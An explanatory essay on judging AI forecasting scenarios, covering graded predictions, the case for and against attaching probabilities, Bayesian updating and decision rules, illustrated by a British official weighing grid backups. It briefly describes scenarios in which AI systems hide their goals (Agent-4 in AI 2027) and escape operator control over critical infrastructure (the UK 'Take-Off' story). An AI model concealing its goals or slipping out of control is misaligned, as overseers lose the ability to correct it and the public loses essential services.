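The most famous successful AI scenario is an essay Daniel Kokotajlo published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, that described AI in each year from 2022 to 2026. Scott Alexander, his later co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten that "he got it all right", then listed some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

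A more systematic evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), grades every prediction for the first three years. The totals below correct a small addition error in the original.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

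The evaluator calls the results impressive, which seems fair because the predictions were specific and Kokotajlo was describing a chatbot industry that hardly existed at the time. He was still far from right about everything, and his predictions were less accurate the further ahead he looked. Kokotajlo also discusses his record in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), but grades from someone else are better evidence.

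Grading some predictions takes judgement. Kokotajlo predicted that the hype would be fading by 2024, because chatbots would already have most of the users they were going to get and growth would have slowed. Some readers thought this described the mood of 2024 very well, but the part about users was wrong. ChatGPT grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science.

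Kokotajlo's skill is harder to judge from the essay's success. Many people wrote in 2021 about the future of AI, and readers in 2026 mostly hear about the one who did well. If fifty people had guessed with equal skill, the most accurate would still have looked gifted. AI 2027 is a fairer test in this respect, because readers considered Kokotajlo a good forecaster before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out.

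### AI 2027's first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 happened at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July 2026, the group thought the figure was about 75%. The scenario came out in April 2025, and in it AI programs better than any human by March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen around March 2028, and at 75%, around November 2027.

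These dates assume a constant pace, which is doubtful because progress accelerates in the scenario. The group has since moved its forecasts earlier again.

The 65% is also an average of very different results. AI's effect on the speed of AI research scored only 17%. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one author said this low score mostly reflected a revised estimate of the starting level. AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 before METR published its finding that AI tools could slow programmers down, and it says its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

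A wrong estimate of the starting point can distort a forecast's grade. Suppose a forecaster thinks a measure is at 10 and will rise to 20 in a year, but it ends the year at 12. Measured from 10, it has made 20% of the expected progress. If it really started at 6, it rose by 6, which is 60% of the expected rise. Part of the error in AI 2027 was likewise in its estimate of the present rather than its prediction of the future.

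The scenario's financial predictions were closer to what happened. Company revenue and valuation together scored 80%, and the same author said that revenue was ahead of the prediction and that valuation had since roughly caught up. Outsiders can check such figures, but the group did most of the available grading itself. Even in the discussion on Second Thoughts, which had published an outside assessment, readers relied on the group's scores.

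The figures also leave out the claims that people argue about most. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned. Events in 2025 could not show whether a system like Agent-4 would hide its goals in 2027.

Forecasts of benchmark scores have a similar limit. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks in 2025. But people can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about how well they track progress towards human-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI gives Lifland and the company Mechanize as an example. A 65% score therefore suggests that AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred in its first year, but it doesn't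 show whether the scenario's later events are likely.

### The UK government's 2023 scenarios

The Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023 and set them in 2030, so a full test is several years away. But some are already outdated. In those at the low end of the capability axis, AI systems still responded only when called upon. By June 2026, the office was describing AI agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention.

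The office cites METR's estimate that the longest software tasks leading models can complete about half the time grew from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It warns that the measure covers particular tasks and does not imply that models can work as independently on others. Even so, AI would have to become less capable for the 2023 scenario "AI Disappoints" to come true as written. The economic disappointment it describes could still happen, since capable systems might spread slowly or earn less than investors hope.

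The access scores show a different weakness. All five 2023 scenarios had either the lowest or the highest possible score, so each described AI as either very closed or very open. By 2026 the world had some of both. A few large companies dominated the most advanced systems, while Chinese developers led in open-weight models. None of the five scenarios described this mixture, although the axis allowed intermediate scores.

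The office did better on the things it treated as fairly certain. The leading models kept improving, a few companies stayed ahead, and international cooperation remained limited, as it was in all five stories. For the new edition, the office kept most of its critical uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence behind them. The 2023 experts seem to have been better at choosing the important questions than at judging how much the answers could change in three years.

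It is unclear whether the scenarios improved any decisions. The office says departments across government have used them and that they are in regular demand. This shows officials find them useful, but a department that tested a policy against "AI Disappoints" in 2025 may have spent part of its time preparing for AI less capable than what already existed.

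## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

A department deciding in 2025 whether to plan for "AI Disappoints" might have wanted to know how likely that scenario was. The UK government gave it no probability, so the department couldn't tell whether the scenario deserved a fifth of its planning time or none, and nobody had an estimate to lower as AI improved. Most people who write scenario sets leave out probabilities on purpose. Some think numbers would spoil the discussion, and others think nobody can produce useful ones. Critics reply that readers will guess the probabilities anyway.

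### The case against numbers

According to Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, Shell chose not to attach probabilities to its scenarios in the 1970s because managers concentrated on the figures. They lost interest in futures that seemed unlikely, even ones that could do great damage. A manager told that a ruinous oil price has a 5% chance may ignore it, although a 5% chance of ruin is a good reason to prepare.

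Wilkinson and Kupers add that nobody has to be for or against a story, so managers can discuss an awkward possibility without contradicting the chief executive. Assigning a probability would reduce that freedom, because anyone who says "40%" has taken a position.

More fundamentally, the Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. The economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes drew similar distinctions between the wars. Keynes thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the chance of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years.

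A probability can describe how unsure someone is about AI, even though, as the office rightly says, a calculation won't remove the uncertainty. The office already describes its uncertainty in words when it says that AI systems will "likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030, and that it expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI. But readers can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%.

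Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, ask whether anyone could check a probability assigned to a scenario. Weather forecasters learn to give accurate probabilities because they make many similar forecasts and soon see the results. Nobody gets that practice with rare or unprecedented events. If one person gives an AI catastrophe this decade a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, the decade will probably pass without one, which would hardly show whose estimate was closer.

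Wright and Goodwin also cite Philip Tetlock's study of about 28,000 predictions by some 280 experts on politics and economics. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models, and many explained away their mistakes by saying that the predicted event had almost happened or still would. Wright and Goodwin worry most that planners will give an extreme event a probability of zero, perhaps without noticing, and then be unprepared for it.

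Wright and Goodwin also have doubts about ordinary scenario planning, because they think it can make people overconfident about particular stories and cover too narrow a range. They suggest starting from an organisation's objectives. Planners estimate the best and worst results they could get, make both more extreme, and ask whether anything could cause them. They repeat this until they can no longer think of a plausible cause. Separately, they list shocks that would not fit into a causal story, such as natural disasters. That list could become very long, so Wright and Goodwin would filter it by perceived likelihood and impact. Even planners who avoid probabilities therefore need a rough idea of what is likely to decide what to leave out.

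### Potential surprise

Derbyshire recommends a different measure, potential surprise, which the British economist G. L. S. Shackle developed mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. A person imagines an outcome and asks how surprised she would be if it happened while she still saw the world as she does today. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible.

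An outcome has zero surprise for someone if she knows of nothing that would prevent it, even if she doesn't expect it. Before a race between ten evenly matched horses, no winner would surprise her, so all ten have zero surprise although each has only a 10% chance. Similarly, she might not be surprised if AI shares crashed in 2028, or if they doubled. Both outcomes can score zero, even though only one can happen, because surprise scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

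Probabilities have to add up to 100%, which Shackle considered a serious fault. Suppose a planner gives three futures 50%, 30% and 20%, then thinks of a fourth and gives it 10%. If she scales the others down in proportion, they fall to 45%, 27% and 18%, even though she has learned nothing against any of them. With Shackle's alternative, potential surprise, she can score the new future without changing the others.

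She could have prevented the problem by setting aside 10% for "something else" from the start. Shackle thought doing so only meant admitting that her list was incomplete, though that is still useful to admit. But she has no good way to choose the figure, and the mechanics who saw a shortened list of car faults gave "all other problems" much too little weight.

Shackle also objected that probabilities based on frequencies need repeated trials under similar conditions. Some choices, which he called crucial decisions, change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them. Shell, for example, could not cut its refining capacity over and over to learn how often that would turn out well. This objection doesn't apply to people who treat probability as a degree of belief, because they don't need repeated trials, but his objection about probabilities having to add up still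 does.

To choose between strategies, a decision-maker identifies the one gain and the one loss from each that most hold her attention, given their size and how surprising they would be. A government considering its own AI data centres might focus on cheap AI for public services as the gain, and on billions spent on outdated chips as the loss. If it rented computing power from abroad instead, it might focus on the money saved and on a foreign supplier cutting it off during a crisis. The government would then compare the two pairs according to how willing it was to risk a loss for a gain.

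This is close to what scenario planners do when they write contrasting stories about extreme but possible futures. Shackle himself wrote to Michael Jefferson, Shell's chief economist, of an "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's scenarios.

Potential surprise also helps explain how a detailed scenario can be both plausible and improbable. If nothing would prevent any step, given the steps before it, then nothing would prevent the whole story. The story of twenty likely steps could therefore have zero potential surprise, even though it had only about a 1% chance of coming true.

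In a horse race, a favourite with a 60% chance and an outsider with a 5% chance might both score zero for surprise, so a government can't use these scores to decide how to divide a budget between scenarios. The scores are better for finding gaps in a scenario set. Something has to happen, so if every scenario in a set would surprise a reader, the set must be missing a future that would not. Someone who finds both the best and the worst AI scenarios astonishing may not have seen a scenario describing the future she expects.

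### If the authors don't, the readers will

Climate scientists had a similar argument in 2001. The year before, the UN's climate panel had published forty scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that policymakers have to judge how likely dangerous warming is. If the experts would not estimate the chances, he argued, users would do it themselves, probably with less knowledge. Even with an equal chance for every scenario, the resulting chance of dangerous warming depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models the user included.

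Schneider was right that users would supply their own estimates. Shell's managers had already mistaken the middle story of three for a best guess, and many researchers later mistakenly called the high-emissions pathway RCP8.5 "business as usual", though neither group needed to write down a percentage to do so.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, replied in the same journal that natural scientists can often estimate probabilities from repeated measurements, but future emissions depend on social and political choices that are linked to one another. They feared that experts' guesses would look like scientific measurements and hide how little anyone knew.

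Human choice makes it difficult to assign probabilities to scenarios, partly because people respond to forecasts. Wright and Goodwin give the example of a prediction that a candidate will win an election, which changes how people vote and so turns out wrong. A government also can't sensibly treat the chance of an AI arms race as fixed while it is deciding whether to start one.

Forecasters can deal with some of this by giving separate probabilities for separate policies. They might give an arms race a 60% chance if the United States rejects a treaty and 30% if it signs. This works reasonably well for the British government, whose decisions probably have a limited effect on how fast the leading American and Chinese companies advance. It is harder for the American government, because much of what it wants to predict is how other countries will react to its choices. Grübler and Nakicenovic's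 fear of false precision also remains, though forecasters can reduce the problem by publishing their disagreements along with their average.

### What a probability can attach to

Schneider's critics also had a stronger case because the scenarios they were defending were not suitable for probabilities. A single detailed storyline has what Wright and Goodwin call an "infinitesimal likelihood". A story in which unemployment reaches 9.3% in May 2029 excludes a future in which it reaches 9.4%. Asking experts whether that story has a 10% or a 20% chance makes sense only if they silently replace it with something broader, and each may choose a different replacement.

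Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2008 that a few detailed storylines can mislead people about the range of possible emissions. The detail makes those storylines seem more likely and makes it harder to think of other routes to the same result, so readers may underestimate how uncertain the future is. They preferred to begin with the quantity a decision depends on, such as total emissions, and consider the many ways it could turn out high or low.

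Another problem is that probabilities for overlapping scenarios need not add up to 100%. A reader could give a 50% chance to an AI arms race, 40% to mass unemployment and 30% to a major AI accident. These total 120% without contradiction, because all three could happen. To get a total of 100%, she would have to assign a probability to each of the eight combinations of these events happening or not, including the one in which none happens.

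Probabilities can add up to 100% only if the options are exclusive, so that no two can both happen, and exhaustive, so that one of them must. This means defining classes of outcomes instead of stories. The UK government's three capability trajectories for 2030 come fairly close, though the government would still have to say which trajectory includes AI that beats experts at three-quarters of tasks. It could then give each trajectory a probability without giving one to Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy, which would only be two examples of the middle trajectory.

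Assigning probabilities to classes of scenarios would fit a compromise that Derbyshire attributes to the forecaster Stephen Millett, who proposed writing plausible scenarios first and adding subjective probabilities afterwards. It wouldn't resolve Shell's worry that managers ignore anything given a low probability. But a class is usually more probable than any single story in it, so fewer serious possibilities would look negligible.

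### Slow, moderate or rapid by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has asked experts to compare three classes of this kind. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise them as follows:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
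- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Robots can do the dishes as quickly as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can perform it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, so slow adoption would not change a rapid scenario into a slow one.

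Each scenario combines many abilities, and the chance that all of them arrive together is small. The survey avoids this problem by asking which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best overall match. This matches every possible future to a scenario, so a world with no further progress counts as slow and one with superintelligence counts as rapid. The probability given for "rapid" therefore doesn't show how likely superintelligence is.

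The institute first put the three scenarios to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. The early announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, said experts gave slow progress a 28% chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030.

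A share of panellists is not a probability. One expert might be certain that exactly 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". Another might think there is a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Both should answer 23%, but only the first is sure that most panellists will not choose "rapid". The institute later changed its wording. In the version that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes on his blog, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid" and 28% "slow", which leaves about half for "moderate".

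Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked a separate sample for probabilities. They invited anyone whose three answers did not add up to 100% to correct them.

| Average probability for 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that AI experts from industry and policy gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. The panel and the economists were different people answering different questions, so the drop from the panel's 23% for "rapid" progress to the economists' 14% doesn't show that experts became more sceptical.

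The AI experts also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The middle half of them put the probability of slow progress anywhere from 16.5% to 60%. This supports Grübler and Nakicenovic's warning, since a government that saw only the average could think the experts knew more than they did. But the survey also published the spread, which readers could not have learned from three stories without numbers.

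METR estimates that leading models can complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time, so parts of the slow scenario may already be out of date. But METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and the models may not meet the survey's standard for reliability. AI might also match the rapid scenario in software and the slow one in robotics, and sensible judges could then disagree about which scenario is the best match.

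### What the classes make possible

Once forecasters have agreed on classes, they can say what they expect in each. Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5% if AI progress had been rapid by 2030. Even 3.5% is far below the yearly doubling in Plan A. Karger and colleagues could also see that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they differed on how fast AI would advance, so more debate about when AGI will arrive would not settle the disagreement.

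Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

| Chance of such a catastrophe | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
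| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A reader can combine these estimates with her own view of AI progress. Suppose she gives slow progress 30%, moderate 50% and rapid 20%, and accepts the experts' figures for 2100. The table has no figure for moderate progress, but if it lies between 2% and 10%, her overall chance of a catastrophe is between about 4% and 8%. The result is only as reliable as the experts' guesses, which nobody can check for an event like this. In this calculation, her estimate depends more on what moderate progress would mean for safety than on moving a few percentage points from "slow" to "rapid".

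Forecasters can check some of their other numbers much sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel predicted how long the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time would be by the end of the year. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The panel may therefore have underestimated the pace of progress in software, and if so, its low figures for rapid progress deserve some caution.

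## How to weigh scenarios that each seem unlikely

Someone who thinks every AI scenario she has read is unlikely may be right about all of them and still need to prepare for some. She can decide which in six steps:

1. Find out what the author wrote the scenario for.
2. Separate the claims that its outcome depends on from details that could easily change.
3. Work out why the story seems implausible.
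4. Divide the possible futures into classes and give each a probability.
5. Adjust the probabilities as evidence arrives.
6. Compare what the available actions would cost and save.

Suppose a British official has to keep the country's electricity and water running. She has just read Take-Off, the bleakest of the government's 2026 scenarios, in which AI systems with hidden goals outperform experts from 2029 and already run critical infrastructure. She finds it unbelievable. Her numbers below are hypothetical.

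### Finding the source of the doubt

The Government Office for Science wrote Take-Off to contrast with four other stories, and assumed in it that the British government would do nothing new. The official therefore shouldn't fault the story for being unlikely or for its oddly passive ministers. If Take-Off were a prediction, she could question the choice of 2029. If it were a recommendation like Plan A, she would need to ask whether anyone would adopt it and whether it would work.

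Next she changes one element at a time and checks whether the outcome could still happen. People could still lose control of the systems if the date moved to 2032. But this disaster would not happen if the systems had the goals their developers intended, or if engineers could switch them off and run the grid by hand. Planners at RAND call an assumption "load-bearing" if a plan would fail without it, and the term can also describe assumptions that a story depends on. The arms race in Take-Off is harder to classify. Commercial rivalry could also lead people to ignore warnings, so the disaster doesn't require an arms race, but it is less likely without one.

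Without its details, the scenario makes a much shorter claim, that AI systems that their operators can't control will seriously disrupt essential services. If a reader can believe this but not the full story, her doubt is about the details and applies only to the story as written. If she thinks too many things go wrong at once, she should check how many separate causes they have, because a single arms race explains several of them.

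If the short claim still sounds bizarre to her, she should look for a step in the story that would fail. She might think, for example, that grid operators would never give an AI system that much authority. Someone who knows the industry could check that objection, but nobody can check the complaint that the story sounds like a film.

### When every view is strange

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* that people can't avoid strange beliefs about the long-run future. He thinks AI could cause an explosion in productivity this century, after which humans or their digital descendants could settle the galaxy. People today would then be living at the start of a brief period in which an almost lifeless galaxy becomes populated. He admits that this sounds crazy, and says it kept him sceptical for years.

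He then considers two kinds of disagreement. A more conservative person might expect the expansion to take 500 years, or even 100,000. That difference is less than a pixel on a chart of the galaxy's whole history, so she also believes that she lives at an extraordinary time. A sceptic might say that the expansion will never happen. To be sure of that, the sceptic would have to be confident of another claim, such as that settling other planets is impossible, that nobody will ever choose to do it, or that humanity will die out and leave no intelligent machines behind.

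Karnofsky gives the sceptic's possibilities a combined probability of more than 50%, but says he would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely. He also points out that the galaxy looks empty, although life has had billions of years to spread through it. He favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would make the present unusual whatever happens next.

The argument is a good answer to anyone who rejects a view only because it is strange. If all the alternatives are strange too, strangeness can't show which is wrong. But Karnofsky uses "wild" in two senses. His own view is wild because it makes this a special time, while the sceptic's is wild because it requires too much confidence. Someone who gives expansion a 40% chance avoids the overconfidence but still accepts a good chance that something very strange will happen.

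The argument doesn't show that expansion is likely, and Karnofsky himself estimates that it probably won't happen. Nor does it show that anything dramatic will happen soon. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he separates the claim that a galactic civilisation could exist eventually from the claim that it could arrive much sooner than people expect. He supports the second claim with a different argument, about economic growth speeding up. A delay of 100,000 years would matter a great deal to a government, even if it may be too small to see on a chart of the galaxy.

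Karnofsky's argument therefore gives the official little help with Take-Off. It works because every view of the very long run is strange, but she can easily imagine an ordinary 2030 in which AI is somewhat better and the power stays on. When she looks only a few years ahead, she can reasonably start with a lower probability for a future unlike anything that has happened before, though she still needs reasons for how low it should be.

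### Probabilities for classes of futures

The official starts with the government's three trajectories for AI capability. She gives slow progress a 30% probability, continued progress 45%, fast progress 15% and "none of these" 10%.

She realises that the last 10% is mostly AI that beats experts at many tasks but not at virtually all of them, which is too capable for the government's middle trajectory and not capable enough for its top one. She decides to count progress as fast if AI beats experts at more than three-quarters of tasks, and splits the 10% evenly between the classes on either side of that line. Every level of capability now belongs to one class, and her probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%. For a question that is harder to divide, such as who will control the most capable systems, she should keep "none of these" as an option and give it a substantial probability, since people tend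 to neglect possibilities that a list leaves out.

Now suppose independent testers report in 2027 that an AI system can complete software projects that would take a skilled person three months. The official estimates how likely this report would be in each kind of future, then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities:

P(class given the report) = P(class) × P(report given the class) / P(report)

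| | Slow | Continued | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the report in such a future | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| The two multiplied | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Updated probability | 10% | 50% | 40% |

The products add up to 0.30, which is the overall chance she would have given the report in advance. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives the last row. Fast progress doubles because the report was twice as likely in a fast future as it was overall. Continued progress stays at 50% because the report's chance in that future, 0.3, equals its overall chance. Even a dramatic report would not have changed her probabilities if it had been equally likely in all three futures.

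If 2027 ends with no such report, she should update in the other direction. The chances of no report were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, so slow progress rises to 39% and fast progress falls to 11%. Someone whose fear of fast progress would grow whether or not the report appeared is making a mistake.

She also can't tell from the updated probabilities whether she has misunderstood the possibilities. They would be the same if the chances in the second row had been 0.001, 0.003 and 0.006, even though she would then have given the report only a 0.3% chance. After such a surprise, she should reconsider what she expects in each class before trusting the result.

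### Questions with dates

The official will learn more if she decides in advance what to watch for. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose attaching a cluster of short-term forecasting questions to each long-term scenario, to combine the imagination of scenario planning with the precision of forecasting. Forecasters do badly on events more than about three to five years away, but they can help predict nearer events that suggest which scenario is coming.

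Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For "Triumphant China", the scenario in which China is most successful, they suggest asking whether China will control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020. They also ask whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network will have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

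Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

Intelligence agencies already watch for warning signs, such as large troop movements before an attack. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters are better, partly because precise wording prevents arguments about what counts as a large movement. Including questions that could disprove a scenario makes analysts less likely to notice only the evidence they expect, and varying the questions keeps one misleading sign from having too much influence. Forecasters can also estimate the answers before the events happen. If they raised their estimate of the chance that China would take Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the US Navy could use that information immediately.

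The official could use an early forecast in the same way. Suppose good forecasters say in early 2027 that the report on three-month software projects has a 60% chance of appearing by December, twice her own estimate. If she trusts them, she can average her two possible updated estimates, giving 60% weight to the one that assumes the report appears and 40% to the one that assumes it doesn't. Her probability of fast progress then rises from 20% to about 29%, months before she knows whether the report will appear.

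The answers to some questions are weaker evidence than they seem. China's economy grew by only about 5% in 2023, but growth above 10% would have been surprising even if the country were on its way to triumph. Suppose a forecaster gave the Triumphant China scenario a 25% chance, and thought growth above 10% had a 10% chance in that scenario and a 1% chance in the others. Learning that growth had not exceeded 10% would lower the scenario's probability only from 25% to about 23%.

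*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), suggests two signs that should make governments reconsider any plan based on slow progress. One is AI completing several-week software projects without help, and the other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Both are sensible to watch, but neither would pass the clairvoyance test as written, because someone who could see the future would still have to ask which projects count, how often the AI has to succeed, and how to measure half of research.

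Sarma and colleagues, who used AI models to draft most of their text, also rate how robust various signals are. They rate trends in computing power and investment highly and predictions of a specific year poorly. But a robust signal may not distinguish between scenarios. If companies would keep buying chips until 2028 in both slow and fast futures, the official would learn very little from strong chip sales in 2027.

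She could also count the same evidence twice. If a second test gave a similar result and she treated it as independent, her probability of fast progress would rise from 40% to 60%. But if both tests measure nearly the same skill, the second adds almost no new evidence, and she should stay close to 40%.

An expert panel's verdict can also be an indicator. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal imagines someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel will call progress rapid 90% of the time if it is, and 20% of the time if it isn't. She should therefore give that verdict a probability of about 36%, well above her 23% for rapid progress itself. If the panel does give that verdict, her probability of rapid progress should rise to only 57% by Bayes' rule, because she expects so many false alarms.

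In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turn the proposal for question clusters into a routine. Planners write scenarios, identify the forces behind each one and the visible signs of those forces, and turn the signs into questions. They keep the questions whose answers would be most useful, then revise the scenarios as forecasts change. Scoblic and Tetlock had warned that the main obstacle would be organisational, since busy officials seldom have time for the distant future. RAND has since ended the forecasting programme that produced this routine.

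A larger weakness is that somebody has to estimate how likely each answer is in each scenario. The official's 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 are guesses, and she will never see enough futures to check them. She should test whether other reasonable values would change her decision.

### Acting on a 5% chance

The official estimates that uncontrolled AI has a 1% chance of severely disrupting essential services if progress is slow or continues, and an 11% chance if it is fast. With her original probabilities, the overall chance is

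0.3 × 1% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

After the report on software projects, it is 5%. She still thinks there is a 95% chance that no such disaster will happen.

A disaster would cost £100 billion. For £2 billion, she could keep enough trained staff and manual equipment to run the services without AI, which would halve the chance of a disaster. At a 5% chance of disaster, the expected loss is £5 billion, so the backup is worth £2.5 billion, more than it costs. At 3%, it would have been worth only £1.5 billion, less than its cost. The evidence has changed whether she should pay for the backup, even though she thought the disaster unlikely both before and after.

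If she builds the backup, she will probably never need it, and some people will then call it a waste, judging the decision by information she didn't have.

She could also wait for the report before paying. She initially gave it a 30% chance of appearing. If it appears, building the backup gains £0.5 billion on average, and if it doesn't, she saves the money. Waiting is therefore better than building at the start, as long as she can finish the backup before a disaster could happen. If training the staff takes three years, she may have to begin before the evidence is clear.

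Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time debating exact probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. They point out that governments plan for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. This is good advice when preparation means writing a plan, which costs little. But bigger preparations compete for money. As Scoblic and Tetlock say, a country that prepared for every imaginable threat could do little else. An official choosing between a backup for the grid and another hospital needs at least a rough probability.

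### Three ways to compare policies

The official's third option is to keep AI out of essential services altogether. This would prevent the disaster but cost £5 billion in lost efficiency. The table shows the expected loss from each policy, including the cost of the policy itself.

| Expected loss, £ billion | Slow | Continued | Fast | Average before the report | Average after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
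| Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Build the backup | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Keep AI out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The simplest rule is to choose the policy with the best expected value, here the lowest average loss. This favours doing nothing before the report and building the backup after it. The rule uses all of the official's beliefs, including how likely she thinks each future is, so bad probability estimates can lead her to the wrong policy.

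Minimax regret doesn't use the probabilities of the scenarios. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario. *Lecture 04* (2025), a set of lecture slides, gives a formula adapted from work by Lempert and Collins. In slightly simpler notation, the regret of action a in scenario x is

R(a, x) = max U(a′, x) − U(a, x)

where U is the value of the result and the maximum is over all available actions a′. If progress is fast, the best policy is to keep AI out, which loses £5 billion. Doing nothing loses £11 billion, so its regret is £6 billion.

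| Regret, £ billion | Slow | Continued | Fast | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Build the backup | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Keep AI out | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, so the official would decide to build the backup both before and after the report. The rule is useful if her colleagues can't agree on how likely fast progress is.

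But the result depends on how she divides up the futures. Suppose she used two scenarios instead, one where a disaster will happen unless someone prevents it and one where no disaster will happen. In the first, doing nothing loses £100 billion, the backup loses £52 billion on average because it works half the time, and keeping AI out still loses £5 billion. The largest regrets for the three options are now £95 billion, £47 billion and £5 billion, so under the rule she should keep AI out. The disaster is no more likely than before, but its 5% chance is now a separate scenario that counts as much as the other 95%. Including an extreme case in a set of scenarios can distort a decision in the same way.

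The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting where members of Congress and experts discussed "no-regrets" actions on advanced AI. Strictly speaking, a no-regrets action is the best choice in every scenario, and none of the official's three options meets that standard. People usually use the term more loosely, to mean an action that takes few resources and is unlikely to look foolish later.

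The third approach, robust decision making, grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s over computer models of combat. In 1982, as British ships sailed to the Falklands, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, and the sceptics questioned the value of that insight. Robert Lempert and other researchers later developed a way to use uncertain models without relying on one prediction. Analysts test a proposed policy against a great many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails, then improve it and test it again.

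The official can do a simple version by varying the overall chance of a disaster. She might call a policy acceptable at a given chance if it costs at most £2 billion more than the best alternative. Doing nothing is then acceptable for any chance up to 7%, the backup up to 10%, and keeping AI out from 3% upwards. If she is confident that the true figure is between zero and 10%, only the backup is acceptable across that whole range.

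If the chance could be 20%, none of the three policies is acceptable at both ends of the range. She could then look for a policy that adapts, such as building the backup now, preparing the rules for keeping AI out, and bringing them into force if her indicators raise her estimate above 10%. She would need indicators that give her enough time to act.

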